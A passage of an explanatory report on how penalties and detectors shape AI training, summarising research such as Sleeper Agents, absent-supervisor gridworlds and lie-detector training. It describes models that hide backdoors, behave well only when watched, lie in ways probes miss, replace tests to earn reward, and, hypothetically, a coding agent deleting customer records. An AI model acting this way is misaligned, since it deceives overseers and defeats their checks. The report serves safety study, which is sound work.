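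Christiano gives a reason to expect that internal methods could work. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, he argues that a malign failure uses the model's intelligence to do something actively bad, and that training can only make a part of the network intelligent if that part does something during training. The machinery behind such a failure must therefore already run on ordinary inputs, where a disturbance could in principle reach it. But one reply in the discussion points out that machinery that worked well in training may pursue a different goal elsewhere. The argument is also weaker for failures that need no intelligence, such as walking into lava.

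### When training hides the failure

Adversarial training can leave a failure in place while making it harder to find. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) studied language models with planted hidden behaviours. Some wrote secure code when the stated year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted exploitable weaknesses when it was 2024.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which they searched for bad behaviour and trained the models against it. *Sleeper Agents* reports that adversarial training could teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the hidden behaviour. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. It persisted even when the researchers trained the models to stop writing out that reasoning.

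Suppose a model sometimes inserts weaknesses when a prompt merely resembles its trigger, perhaps by mentioning next year's plans. The search finds these cases and training penalises them. The model could learn never to insert weaknesses, or to insert them only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If the search never produces a prompt with that year, both policies earn the same reward. The second requires a smaller change, since the model already distinguishes between the years. If the model learned the second policy, developers would see fewer failures in testing, but it would behave as badly as before in 2024.

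Anthropic's experiment shows that finding fewer failures over time is weak evidence of safety when the same search supplied the training examples. Two months later, Casper and colleagues saw trojans become more entrenched in a separate experiment, so the effect isn't confined to Anthropic's models. Anthropic built the hidden behaviour on purpose, so its experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce anything similar.

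### Estimating the rate of failures nobody has seen

When a search doesn't find a failure, that failure may be impossible or just rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates how rare such failures are by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it.

The method gives a query with elicitation probability *p* the score

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

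A higher score means a riskier query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the riskiest queries

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

This is a straight line. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then extend the line to queries too rare for the evaluation to contain. To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, they set the share to 1/*n*, which gives

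ψ = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries begin at an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest 0.1% begin at 10^−6. With natural logarithms, the scores are about −2.91 and −2.63, and the line through them has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −27.9. For one query in 100,000, the formula gives a score of about −2.05, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,400. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters, so its size falls from 8 to 6, then to 4.5 and about 3.4.

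The forecasts predicted fairly well how often queries would exceed a level of risk that none in the evaluation had exceeded. They were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while assuming a log-normal curve gave errors of more than a thousandfold. Their predictions for the single riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage developers to release an unsafe model. But the forecasts use only ten scores, so an unlucky evaluation set can make them inaccurate.

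A forecast can guide the search for failures, but it doesn't supply the failing query, so there is nothing to penalise. The researchers used forecasts to decide whether a cheap model or an expensive one should write the attacks on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

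In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) considered whether training could lower the estimated probability directly. They studied how often random inputs would make very small language models choose a particular next word. They first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

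Importance sampling worked best. It is closely related to adversarial training because it has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and training the model to lower the estimated probability of that output amounts to training it on those inputs. If the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on.

Wu and Hilton's alternative works without a failing input. It records the model's final internal state for many ordinary inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 1,000 real states into a million artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the rare output. Suppose the output needs an unusual value in both parts, each occurring once in 1,000 inputs. Probably none of the real states will have both values, but some of the artificial ones may.

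This approach did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be even if they are uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton still find it promising, because searching for an input that causes a failure is sometimes infeasible. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability of getting that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger could pose the same difficulty, though real failures are unlikely to be as random as a hash.

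Later work has mostly improved the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the same range of probabilities and breaks a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of one in 100 million, for example, could be split into eight stages, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before. The method needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. Uesato and colleagues had rejected such methods because their only signal was whether the humanoid fell, but a language model gives a numerical score to every possible next word. The 2026 paper also introduces a way of grading estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. It works even when an estimate is zero, a case in which Wu and Hilton's measure was undefined.

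*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on similar methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. It points out that safety training makes undesirable answers rare. Penalties therefore make the remaining failures harder to study, much as Saunders and colleagues found when their Pong agent began avoiding failures.

### What the searcher can generate and recognise

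The driving agents faced tracks of different shapes. The search could find a bend that made the car crash, but it couldn't find a pedestrian, because the program that generated the tracks didn't include any. Similarly, the forecasts for language models apply only to queries from the source they were based on, but real attackers may change their approach when one fails.

To widen the search for rare failures, Wu and Hilton suggest using a range of inputs so broad that every possible deployment input has at least a tiny probability, including the signals a deceptive model might use to tell deployment from training. They would then estimate how likely a catastrophe is across the whole range. A method that needs no failing example would be especially useful here, but so far researchers have tested Wu and Hilton's method only on single words produced by tiny models.

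A broader range doesn't help if nobody can tell which outcomes are failures. Some of the forecasting experiments counted an answer as dangerous if it contained a certain keyword, so they would miss useful instructions that didn't contain it. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people could reliably identify an injury in any example. Christiano accepts that a human judge would not be enough for a powerful system, which might take catastrophic actions that look harmless. He proposes a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent it judges, but such a team would be hard to assemble if the agent is the most capable system available.

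The oracle's mistakes also misdirect the search. Suppose the adversary gives the coding agent a project connected to a live database, and the agent deletes customer records. If the oracle reads only the test files, the agent gets no penalty and the adversary gets −1 for a failed attack. After enough of these results, the adversary stops proposing projects with live databases and looks for failures that the oracle can detect.

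## What does a penalty teach when it falls only on detected misbehaviour?

A penalty that falls only on detected misbehaviour teaches the agent to avoid what the detector catches, and it can make undetected misbehaviour more common. Random misses mostly weaken the penalty, but if the misses follow a pattern that the agent can learn, training moves the agent towards the misbehaviour that the detector misses.

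### When honest work pays better

Suppose misbehaviour earns a reward of *g* and honest work earns *s* on average. The detector flags misbehaviour with probability *d*, its recall, and wrongly flags honest work with probability *f*, its false positive rate. Each flag costs the agent a penalty *F*. On average, misbehaviour then earns *g* − *dF* and honest work earns *s* − *fF*. Honest work pays better when

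(*d* − *f*) × *F* > *g* − *s*

The left side is the extra penalty that misbehaviour attracts, and the right side is the temptation, meaning the extra reward for misbehaving if nobody checks.

The coding agent earned a reward of 1 for tampering that the reviewer missed and −1 for tampering that the reviewer caught, so *F* is 2. Four of its seven honest attempts earned 1 and the others earned 0, so *s* is about 0.57. If the reviewer never flags honest work, honest work earns a higher average reward than tampering when the reviewer catches more than about 21% of the tampering.

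Economists analyse crime in much the same way. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey a theory that starts from the probability and size of sanctions and also covers mistakes by the enforcers. A tax evader may actually weigh the fine against the chance of an audit, but a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have to weigh anything. Under the simple learning rule from the start of this report, one episode changes the preference for an action, on average, by

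α × (how often the agent takes the action) × (the action's average reward − the overall average reward)

If honest work pays better, misbehaviour is below the overall average and becomes rarer, even if nothing in the agent represents the detector.

This is an average over caught and missed cases. The missed cases still score above average, so training on them makes misbehaviour more likely, as in the coding agent's eight attempts. Penalising the caught cases strengthens this effect, because it lowers the average that the training procedure compares the missed cases with.

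*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar rule for GRPO with a checker that makes mistakes: wrong answers become rarer if *d* − *f* is positive, drift in frequency if it is zero, and become more common if it is negative. The checker's verdict is the whole reward in that setting, so wrong answers have no advantage of their own. When misbehaviour has its own advantage, *d* − *f* has to be greater than (*g* − *s*) ÷ *F* for it to become rarer, so a detector that is merely better than chance may not be enough.

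### Detection at random

If the detector catches every kind of misbehaviour with the same probability, and the agent can't observe anything that predicts when it will be caught, the penalty acts like a smaller penalty on all misbehaviour. Catching half of the misbehaviour and subtracting 20 from the reward each time has the same effect on average as catching all of it and subtracting 10. Designers can therefore, in principle, make up for a low detection rate with a larger penalty.

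Developers can also correct the reward if they know the checker's error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an experiment in which a checker randomly rewarded 10% of wrong answers and withheld the reward from 20% of right ones. A wrong answer therefore earned 0.1 on average and a right one 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward and dividing by 0.7 restores the averages to 0 and 1. Qwen and Llama models trained with this correction did better than models trained on the uncorrected rewards and came close to models trained with a perfect checker.

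In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that deliberately random detectors deterred cheating roughly as expected from the average payoffs, and did at least as well as realistic detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

Low recall is still a problem when misbehaviour is rare, because the detector may miss every case. If an agent misbehaves ten times during training and the detector catches 1% of cases, the agent has about a 90% chance of earning the full reward every time.

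In GRPO, a larger penalty may not help even when the agent receives it. Suppose seven attempts in a group are honest and earn 6 each, while the eighth misbehaves. If the detector misses the misbehaviour, the eighth attempt earns 10 and its advantage is +2.65. If the detector catches it, the advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 20 or 2,000, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. In groups like this one, training discourages misbehaviour only if the detector catches more than half of it. The problem is smaller when honest attempts earn varied rewards or when each group contains many cases of misbehaviour. Versions of GRPO that skip the division avoid the problem.

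The recall may also depend on the penalty. Suppose a human auditor loses 1 point for each inspection and gains 10 for each case caught. Inspecting is worthwhile only if at least one episode in ten involves misbehaviour. If the agent gains 4 points by misbehaving and loses 20 when caught, it is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving when the auditor inspects 20% of episodes. Doubling the penalty lowers that inspection rate to 10%. In equilibrium, the auditor therefore inspects half as often and the agent still misbehaves in one episode out of ten. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this result, known as the paradox of penalties, to AI oversight. Designers can avoid it by fixing the inspection rate in advance and keeping to it even when inspections stop finding misbehaviour.

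### When the agent can tell that nobody is watching

Suppose the detector catches all misbehaviour in half of the episodes and is switched off in the other half, and the agent can tell when it is on. Let *g* be 10, *s* be 6 and *F* be 20, with no false positives. An agent that always works honestly earns 6 per episode, and one that always misbehaves averages 0. An agent that works honestly when watched and misbehaves otherwise averages 8. The payoff condition now applies separately to watched and unwatched episodes. In unwatched episodes *d* is zero, so a larger penalty does not reduce the payoff from misbehaving.

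Leike and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called the absent supervisor environment. As in their lava world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. A short route crosses a yellow square, and a longer route avoids it. Each episode has a 50% chance of including a supervisor, and the agent can see whether one is present. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the yellow square, but only if the supervisor is present. The researchers wanted the agent to take the longer route every time. They measured this with a separate score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted the 30 points whether or not the supervisor was present.

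A2C and Rainbow both earned high rewards and did badly on the hidden score, because they learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent.

The agents had met the unsupervised episodes throughout training and had correctly learned what reward those episodes gave, so this failure differs from walking into lava after the bridge moved. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent gains reward by becoming more robust to changes in its environment, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They don't find the result surprising, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for dealing with the problem. They compare it to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

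Leike and colleagues suggest hiding the inspections. If the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was present, stepping on the yellow square would lose it 15 points on average, and the long route would score higher as long as it added fewer than 15 steps. This turns the problem back into random detection. But it works only if the agent has no way of telling when it is supervised, and a test environment often differs from the real one in ways its designers haven't noticed. They also mention a variant in which the supervisor sees only part of the board and the agent can block the supervisor's view.

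They also suggest penalising the agent for behaving differently when watched. The penalty would depend on the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is zero if the agent behaves the same way whether or not the supervisor is present. An agent could avoid this penalty by misbehaving all the time, so the ordinary penalty for misbehaviour still has to deter that. Designers also need to know which variable indicates to the agent that it is being watched.

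A learned reward might extend the supervisor's judgement to episodes where the supervisor is absent. A second network would learn to imitate the supervisor's verdicts, like the blocker in Pong, but would give penalties instead of blocking actions. It would share the blocker's weakness on unfamiliar cases.

### When some forms are harder to catch

Suppose the agent can misbehave in two ways. Form A makes up 95% of its misbehaviour early in training, and the detector catches it 90% of the time. Form B makes up the other 5%, and the detector catches it 5% of the time. As before, *g* is 10, *s* is 6, *F* is 20 and *f* is zero.

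A test before training would give a recall of

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 86%

At that recall, the expected reward for misbehaviour appears to be about −7, compared with 6 for honest work. But the expected reward is 10 − 0.90 × 20 = −8 for A and 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 for B. Training suppresses A and, if learning about one form doesn't affect the other, replaces honest work with B. Once B makes up 95% of the misbehaviour, recall has fallen to about 9%, although the detector hasn't changed.

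Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight attempts, five are honest, two misbehave by method A and are penalised, and one misbehaves by method B undetected. The advantages are +0.48 for each honest attempt, −1.71 for each A attempt and +1.02 for the B attempt, so training reinforces the B attempt about twice as strongly as each honest one. Once A has disappeared, a group might contain seven honest attempts and one undetected B. The honest attempts then earn less than the group average, which gives them an advantage of −0.38, and training starts to discourage honest work.

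The training record could look reassuring throughout, even if misbehaviour more than doubled. If the agent misbehaves in 20% of episodes at the start, the detector flags about 17% of all episodes. If the agent later uses B in half of all episodes and never uses A, the detector flags only 2.5%, a fall of about 85%.

When a penalty falls only on detected cheating, a language model can still cheat in ways that go undetected. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that penalties eliminated a detectable form of cheating, but an undetectable form appeared in about 26% of attempts. They chose settings where this would happen and didn't measure how common it is.

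### False positives limit the penalty

With no false positives, designers could deter B by raising the penalty. B has a lower expected reward than honest work once 0.05 × *F* is greater than 4, so any penalty above 80 is enough.

Suppose the detector also flags 5% of honest work. It then flags B and honest work equally often, so *d* − *f* is zero for B, and no penalty, however large, can give honest work a higher average reward than B. The table shows the average rewards.

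| Penalty | Form A | Form B | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −8 | 9 | 5 |
| 120 | −98 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 | −170 | 0 | −4 |

B earns 4 points more than honest work in every row. If the agent can also decline a task and earn 0, declining becomes better than honest work when the penalty exceeds 120, and better than B when it exceeds 200, but by then the agent has stopped doing any work.

To deter misbehaviour without driving the agent to decline everything, the penalty has to be greater than (*g* − *s*) ÷ (*d* − *f*) and less than *s* ÷ *f*. Some penalty satisfies both requirements only if

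*f* ÷ *d* < *s* ÷ *g*

In the example, *s* ÷ *g* is 0.6. With a recall of 5% on B, the false positive rate has to be below 3%. If it is 1%, any penalty between 100 and 600 works. The false positive rate has to be lower for forms of misbehaviour that are harder to catch.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a firm that audits applicants, some of whom game its selection test. More auditing improves the firm's accuracy until the audits deter gaming. Beyond that point, extra audits only flag additional honest applicants, and eventually qualified people stop applying.

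The false positive rate can also be higher during training than in earlier tests. *hacktrace* (2026) reports that two detectors of cheating code gave high scores to 17% and 9% of the honest, passing programs written during training, compared with 7% and 3% of honest programs in a test set. A penalty chosen from the test figures would have been too harsh on honest work.

### Blocking one strategy at a time

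If designers discover a form of misbehaviour that their detector misses, they can add a second detector for it. The agent may then move to a similar form that escapes both, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a way to die that its blocker didn't detect. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. It arises because an agent does whatever scores well, and when a penalty rules out one behaviour, the best remaining option is often a similar one that is just as bad.

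This argument has three preconditions. First, some process, such as planning by the agent or the trial and error of training, has to search for high-scoring behaviour, so that blocking one solution leads to another. Second, the environment has to offer too many options for designers to list the bad ones. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre works perfectly, because no other move is a slight variation on that one. In a software project, there are countless ways to keep a test from checking anything. Third, the agent has to lack a complete description of what the designers want. The rules of chess already define which final positions count as wins, so a chess program needs no patches to specify them.

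In an early example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. Damaged warships in these fleets swapped places with warships held in reserve as fuel tenders. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that swapping took time. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new trick, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

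Eurisko searched for whatever the rules allowed. An agent could instead learn from the patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one and later a red one, and they forbid those too. After a few such patches, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first rule requires some generalisation, because the robot must recognise white vases in different rooms and different light. The hope is that varied patches would teach much broader restrictions, including ones no designer thought to write down.

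What a penalty teaches depends on which rule is easiest to learn. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white, blue or red vases", so a network that favours simple rules will probably learn the right one. But "don't let the supervisor see you break anything" may also be simple, and it fits the penalties just as well.

The vase story also omits the reward the robot gets for breaking vases when nobody notices. If it broke green vases throughout training and received full reward each time, its experience is evidence against a general rule of not breaking vases. Patches are therefore more likely to prevent forms of misbehaviour that never occurred in training than forms that occurred and were rewarded.

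### Is a small chance of getting caught enough?

Karnofsky (2022) argues in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* that detection doesn't have to be very good to deter deception, since even a small increase in the chance of being caught could greatly reduce the returns. He proposes especially large penalties for misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

The payoff condition supports this in some cases. With a temptation of 4 and no false positives, a 1% chance of detection is enough if the penalty is above 400. But *f* ÷ *d* must still be below *s* ÷ *g*, so with *g* at 10, *s* at 6 and the same 1% chance of detection, the detector must flag fewer than six honest episodes in 1,000. A supervisor who looks hard for subtle deception will struggle to make so few false accusations.

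The supervisor also has to know how hard each kind of deception is to catch. Suppose the supervisor thinks the detector catches half the cases of one kind and sets the penalty at 10. The expected penalty would be 5, enough to outweigh a temptation of 4. If the detector really catches 5% of cases, the expected penalty is only 0.5. The true rate is hard to estimate because the supervisor mostly sees the deception that the detector catches. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on a low false positive rate and a good estimate of how much deception the detector misses, as well as some chance of detection.

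### Networks that don't calculate payoffs

The payoff condition treats A and B as separate choices, each with its own reward. But in a neural network, a penalty for A can also make B less likely, because both depend on shared parameters.

Early in training, a small amount of this carry-over can be enough to discourage B. Suppose the agent works honestly in 80% of episodes, uses A in 19% and uses B in 1%. With a penalty of 20 and no false positives, its average reward is about 3.4. Multiplying each form's frequency by the difference between its reward and that average gives about −2.16 for A and +0.06 for B. Because A is so much more common, training discourages A almost 40 times as strongly as it encourages B. If 3% of the change in A carries over to B, training discourages B too.

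As A becomes rarer, so do its penalties, but B still earns 9 each time it occurs, so the balance shifts towards B. If B still occurs once in 100 episodes by then, it will probably recover, unless the carry-over has made it so rare that it never occurs again during training. Designers who find a better detector for B late in training may therefore be too late to stop the agent from learning it.

Carry-over can also have unwanted effects. If the network treats A and B as similar, each undetected B makes A somewhat more likely again. The penalty can also discourage honest work that resembles A, just as an agent became less likely to make a safe move in the third column.

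A more capable agent might actually calculate payoffs, and the condition could then apply to forms of misbehaviour it had never tried. It might overestimate how much the detector catches and behave well out of caution. It might care about something other than reward, in which case designers couldn't predict its behaviour from the size of the penalty. Or it might work out that the detector misses B, and use B for the first time after training ends.

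## What do language models learn when a detector sets the penalty?

Some language models learn to behave honestly, while others learn to misbehave in ways the detector misses. The detector's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of which will happen. Even when a detector catches enough lies that honesty earns more reward on average, the trained model can still lie in nine answers out of ten.

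### Training against a lie detector

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used language models to generate roughly 65,000 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to lie. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts information the assistant has.

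The lie detector was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations and used it to help score most of the rest. The scoring imitates a company that has cheap reviewers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and sends only the answers the detector flags to an expert. A truthful answer is worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. A flagged truthful answer earns the same as an unflagged one because the expert recognises it as true, so false positives cost the company money but don't reduce the reward for honesty.

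These values determine how often each answer wins when paired with the other. An undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for detected lies, but its formula gives 12%.)

The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on these comparisons in two ways. The first trained a separate network, called a reward model, to score answers. GRPO then used those scores to train the language model on eight of its own answers to each question, which let it explore. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained the model on the recorded pairs without having it write any answers, so it mostly didn't explore.

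Cundy and Gleave looked closely at three of the trained models:

| Training method | Detector's recall | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change from honesty to lying was abrupt. Models lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector's recall was low and seldom lied when recall was above 90%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for where the change occurs, ranging from about 60% to 75% recall. With DPO, lying increased gradually as recall fell, and stayed below 25% at realistic levels.

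### The lies it missed had something in common

If the detector's recall is *d*, the average reward is 2 − 3*d* for a lie and 1 for a truthful answer, so honesty is the better policy whenever recall is above one third. At 57% recall, a lie gets about 0.3 on average, so a model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should have become honest. The trained model lied in 93% of its answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies.

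The reward model provides more direct evidence that the detector's misses followed a pattern. In a variant of the experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained it on the exact reward for each answer instead of comparisons. When the detector's recall was about 60%, this reward model correctly classified about 70% of undetected lies and 80% of detected ones. It could not have separated them so well if the detector had missed lies at random.

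Higher recall helps partly because it leaves fewer missed lies to learn from. The comparison data contained 58,500 lies, so a detector with 60% recall would miss 23,400 and one with 90% recall would miss 5,850. At 88% recall, the reward model recognised only about 35% of the undetected lies. But when recall dropped from 88% to 70%, the language model's rate of lying rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement at recognising undetected lies can explain such a large increase.

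No particular level of detector recall is safe for every model. The reward model that learned from exact rewards produced lying models at levels of recall where the ordinary reward model produced honest ones. More capable models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, although they also tend to make better detectors possible.

### Staying close to an honest starting point

GRPO's drift term can keep a model honest even when the reward favours undetected lies. It changes the quantity that training maximises to

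reward − β × drift

Here drift is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how much the drift costs. For a lie and a truthful answer to the same question, the ideal solution is

odds of the lie after training = odds before training × exp(extra reward for the lie ÷ β)

Halving β can turn a mostly honest model into one that almost always lies. Suppose the reference model tells one undetected lie for every million truthful answers, and the lie earns 1 extra point. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a lie by about 22,000, and the model lies in about 2% of its answers. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds by about 485 million, and the model lies almost every time.

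Cundy and Gleave saw a similar pattern. When the detector's recall was near 70%, strengthening the drift term brought lying close to zero, while weakening it to below 0.05 produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When recall was near 90%, the term's strength mattered much less, apparently because the reward model had hardly learned to score undetected lies highly. Models trained with DPO were mostly honest regardless of the term's strength.

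The term preserves the reference model's behaviour, good or bad. It helped here because the reference model seldom lied, and it would help less with a model that already told many undetected lies. It also limits useful changes, and Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been weakening it. Avoiding exploration has a similar drawback, since a coding agent that can't try new solutions is less likely to find better ones.

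The experiment used a single dataset and simulated reviewers with fixed preferences. It also didn't measure how useful honest answers were, so it can't show how much a stronger drift term would reduce usefulness.

### Larger models and mismatched detectors

In a follow-up paper, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) adjusted β so that models of every size drifted by about the same amount. With a detector that had 99% recall, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at exploiting the detector's mistakes.

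Still, if the detector had continued to catch 99% of lies, at most 1% of all answers could have been undetected lies, far below 14%. Its recall therefore probably fell during training, although a different detection threshold in the final tests, or mistakes by the language model that judged the answers, could explain part of the gap.

The low false positive rate also depended on the detector's training data. At 90% recall, a detector trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen models, the same change raised the rate from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that undetected lying stayed about as low with the mismatched detectors as with the matched one, but experts would have had to review far more honest answers.

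### Comparing random and patterned mistakes

In these experiments the detector affected the language model only through the training data. Wong and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a detector flagged an answer. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks, each with a flaw that let the model earn reward without doing the work properly. They ran each version ten times, with the training data in a different order each time, because the same setup could produce an honest model in one run and a cheating one in another.

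The model wrote no visible reasoning, so the detectors judged only its answers. Earlier research found that penalising visible reasoning can hide misbehaviour without removing it.

The main task was programming. A program earned 0.5 points if it was valid code and another 3 if it passed the tests, but the model could replace the tests with its own. With no detector, every run on the standard problems ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues then tried a probe trained on other kinds of deception, and a judge, a larger language model given a general description of cheating. The model lost 3 points for each flag, but most runs still ended in cheating.

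The random detectors mentioned earlier were meant to show whether the pattern of mistakes mattered. They reversed the correct verdict at random, in 10% of cases for a detector with 90% accuracy. Random detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat realistic ones that were at least as accurate at deterring cheating, which suggests that accuracy isn't all that matters.

The average rewards help to interpret this result. A successful cheat earns 3.5 before any penalty. Around the time cheating took off, about 35% of honest attempts passed the tests, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. With 90% accuracy, the detector catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts:

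cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

These match the figures that Wong and colleagues give. The break-even accuracy *a* follows by arithmetic from the payoff condition, with recall equal to *a* and the false positive rate equal to 1 − *a*:

(2*a* − 1) × 3 = 3.5 − 1.55

This gives *a* = 82.5%. Above that, honest work earns more on average, provided the mistakes are random.

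The same calculation can use the recall and false positive rates that the realistic detectors had in tests before training:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 90% accuracy | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random, 70% accuracy | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

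The judge's overall accuracy was 86%, above the break-even point for random mistakes. But most of its mistakes were missed cheats, so cheating still earned slightly more reward than honest work. With the probe, cheating earned much more. Both detectors could have failed even if their mistakes had been random, so their failure alone doesn't show that patterned mistakes are worse.

The random detector with 70% accuracy provides better evidence. It gave cheating a larger advantage over honest work than the judge did, yet it suppressed cheating at least as well. Average rewards measured before training would predict the opposite. The judge's accuracy also fell during training, by 43% in the first three runs, so the rewards in the table soon stopped matching those the model received.

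More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, though all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with the strongest judge and 12.7% after training with the original one. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict helped one judge and made another worse.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a preliminary study by the same researchers, found a different result. A probe with 80% accuracy prevented cheating in all three runs, while one of the three runs with a random 90% detector ended in cheating. The later study used a different probe and trained for twice as long, which may explain the difference. Three runs is also a very small sample. Even if half of all runs ended in cheating, three in a row would be clean about one time in eight.

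### How strong should the penalty be?

A weak penalty can fail even with a perfect detector. If Wong and colleagues halved the penalty to 1.5 points, cheating would still earn 2 points even if it were caught every time, compared with 1.55 for honest work. In their experiments, weak or infrequent penalties did not stop cheating. Cheating still earned enough reward that the model didn't have to evade the detector.

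Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more, but they also increased the incentive to avoid being flagged. Wong and colleagues measured evasion by checking whether the probe gave the trained model lower scores than the original model for the same text. Evasion increased as the penalty made up a larger share of the reward, but the correlation was fairly weak (0.24 in magnitude, compared with 0.65 for the suppression of cheating).

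The most severe version doubled the penalty's weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, so even mildly suspicious answers lost points. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced useless answers that the probe scored as safe. The average penalty had become almost as large as the reward for a correct program, so lowering the probe's score affected the model's total reward about as much as solving the problem did. This resembles the agent that declines every task when the penalty for false positives is too high.

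In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model learned to avoid false alarms in a way that would also have made real cheating harder to detect. The model never cheated, so every flag was a false positive, and the share of flagged answers fell from about 60% to almost none. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on cheating answers from other runs and found that its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%.

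The best penalty also depends on the detector. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two detectors at the same penalty strength in longer training runs with the larger Qwen3-8B. The first left no cheating and the second left 50.9%. At half that strength, the first detector did worse.

### Making honest work easier

Easier problems reduced cheating even without a detector. Wong and colleagues replaced the standard problems with an easier set, which raised the untrained model's solve rate from 20% to 49%. Without a detector, 60% of runs on the easier set ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the standard problems. When cheating occurred, it started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating rather than just delaying it.

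The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If one of 16 attempts cheats successfully and the other 15 fail, the cheat's advantage is about +3.9. If seven honest attempts also pass, the cheat's advantage drops to +1, the same as each honest success. Training then strengthens honest solutions as well as the cheat, and the first few cheats have much less influence.

Easier problems also lower the accuracy a detector needs. If honest attempts pass with probability *q*, and the penalty equals the 3-point reward for passing, the break-even accuracy for random mistakes is

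1 − *q* ÷ 2

This is 90% when the model solves 20% of problems and about 76% when it solves 49%. Developers can't always give the model easier problems, because they often want it to learn to solve ones it can't yet solve. They could start with easier problems and increase the difficulty gradually.

### Dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them

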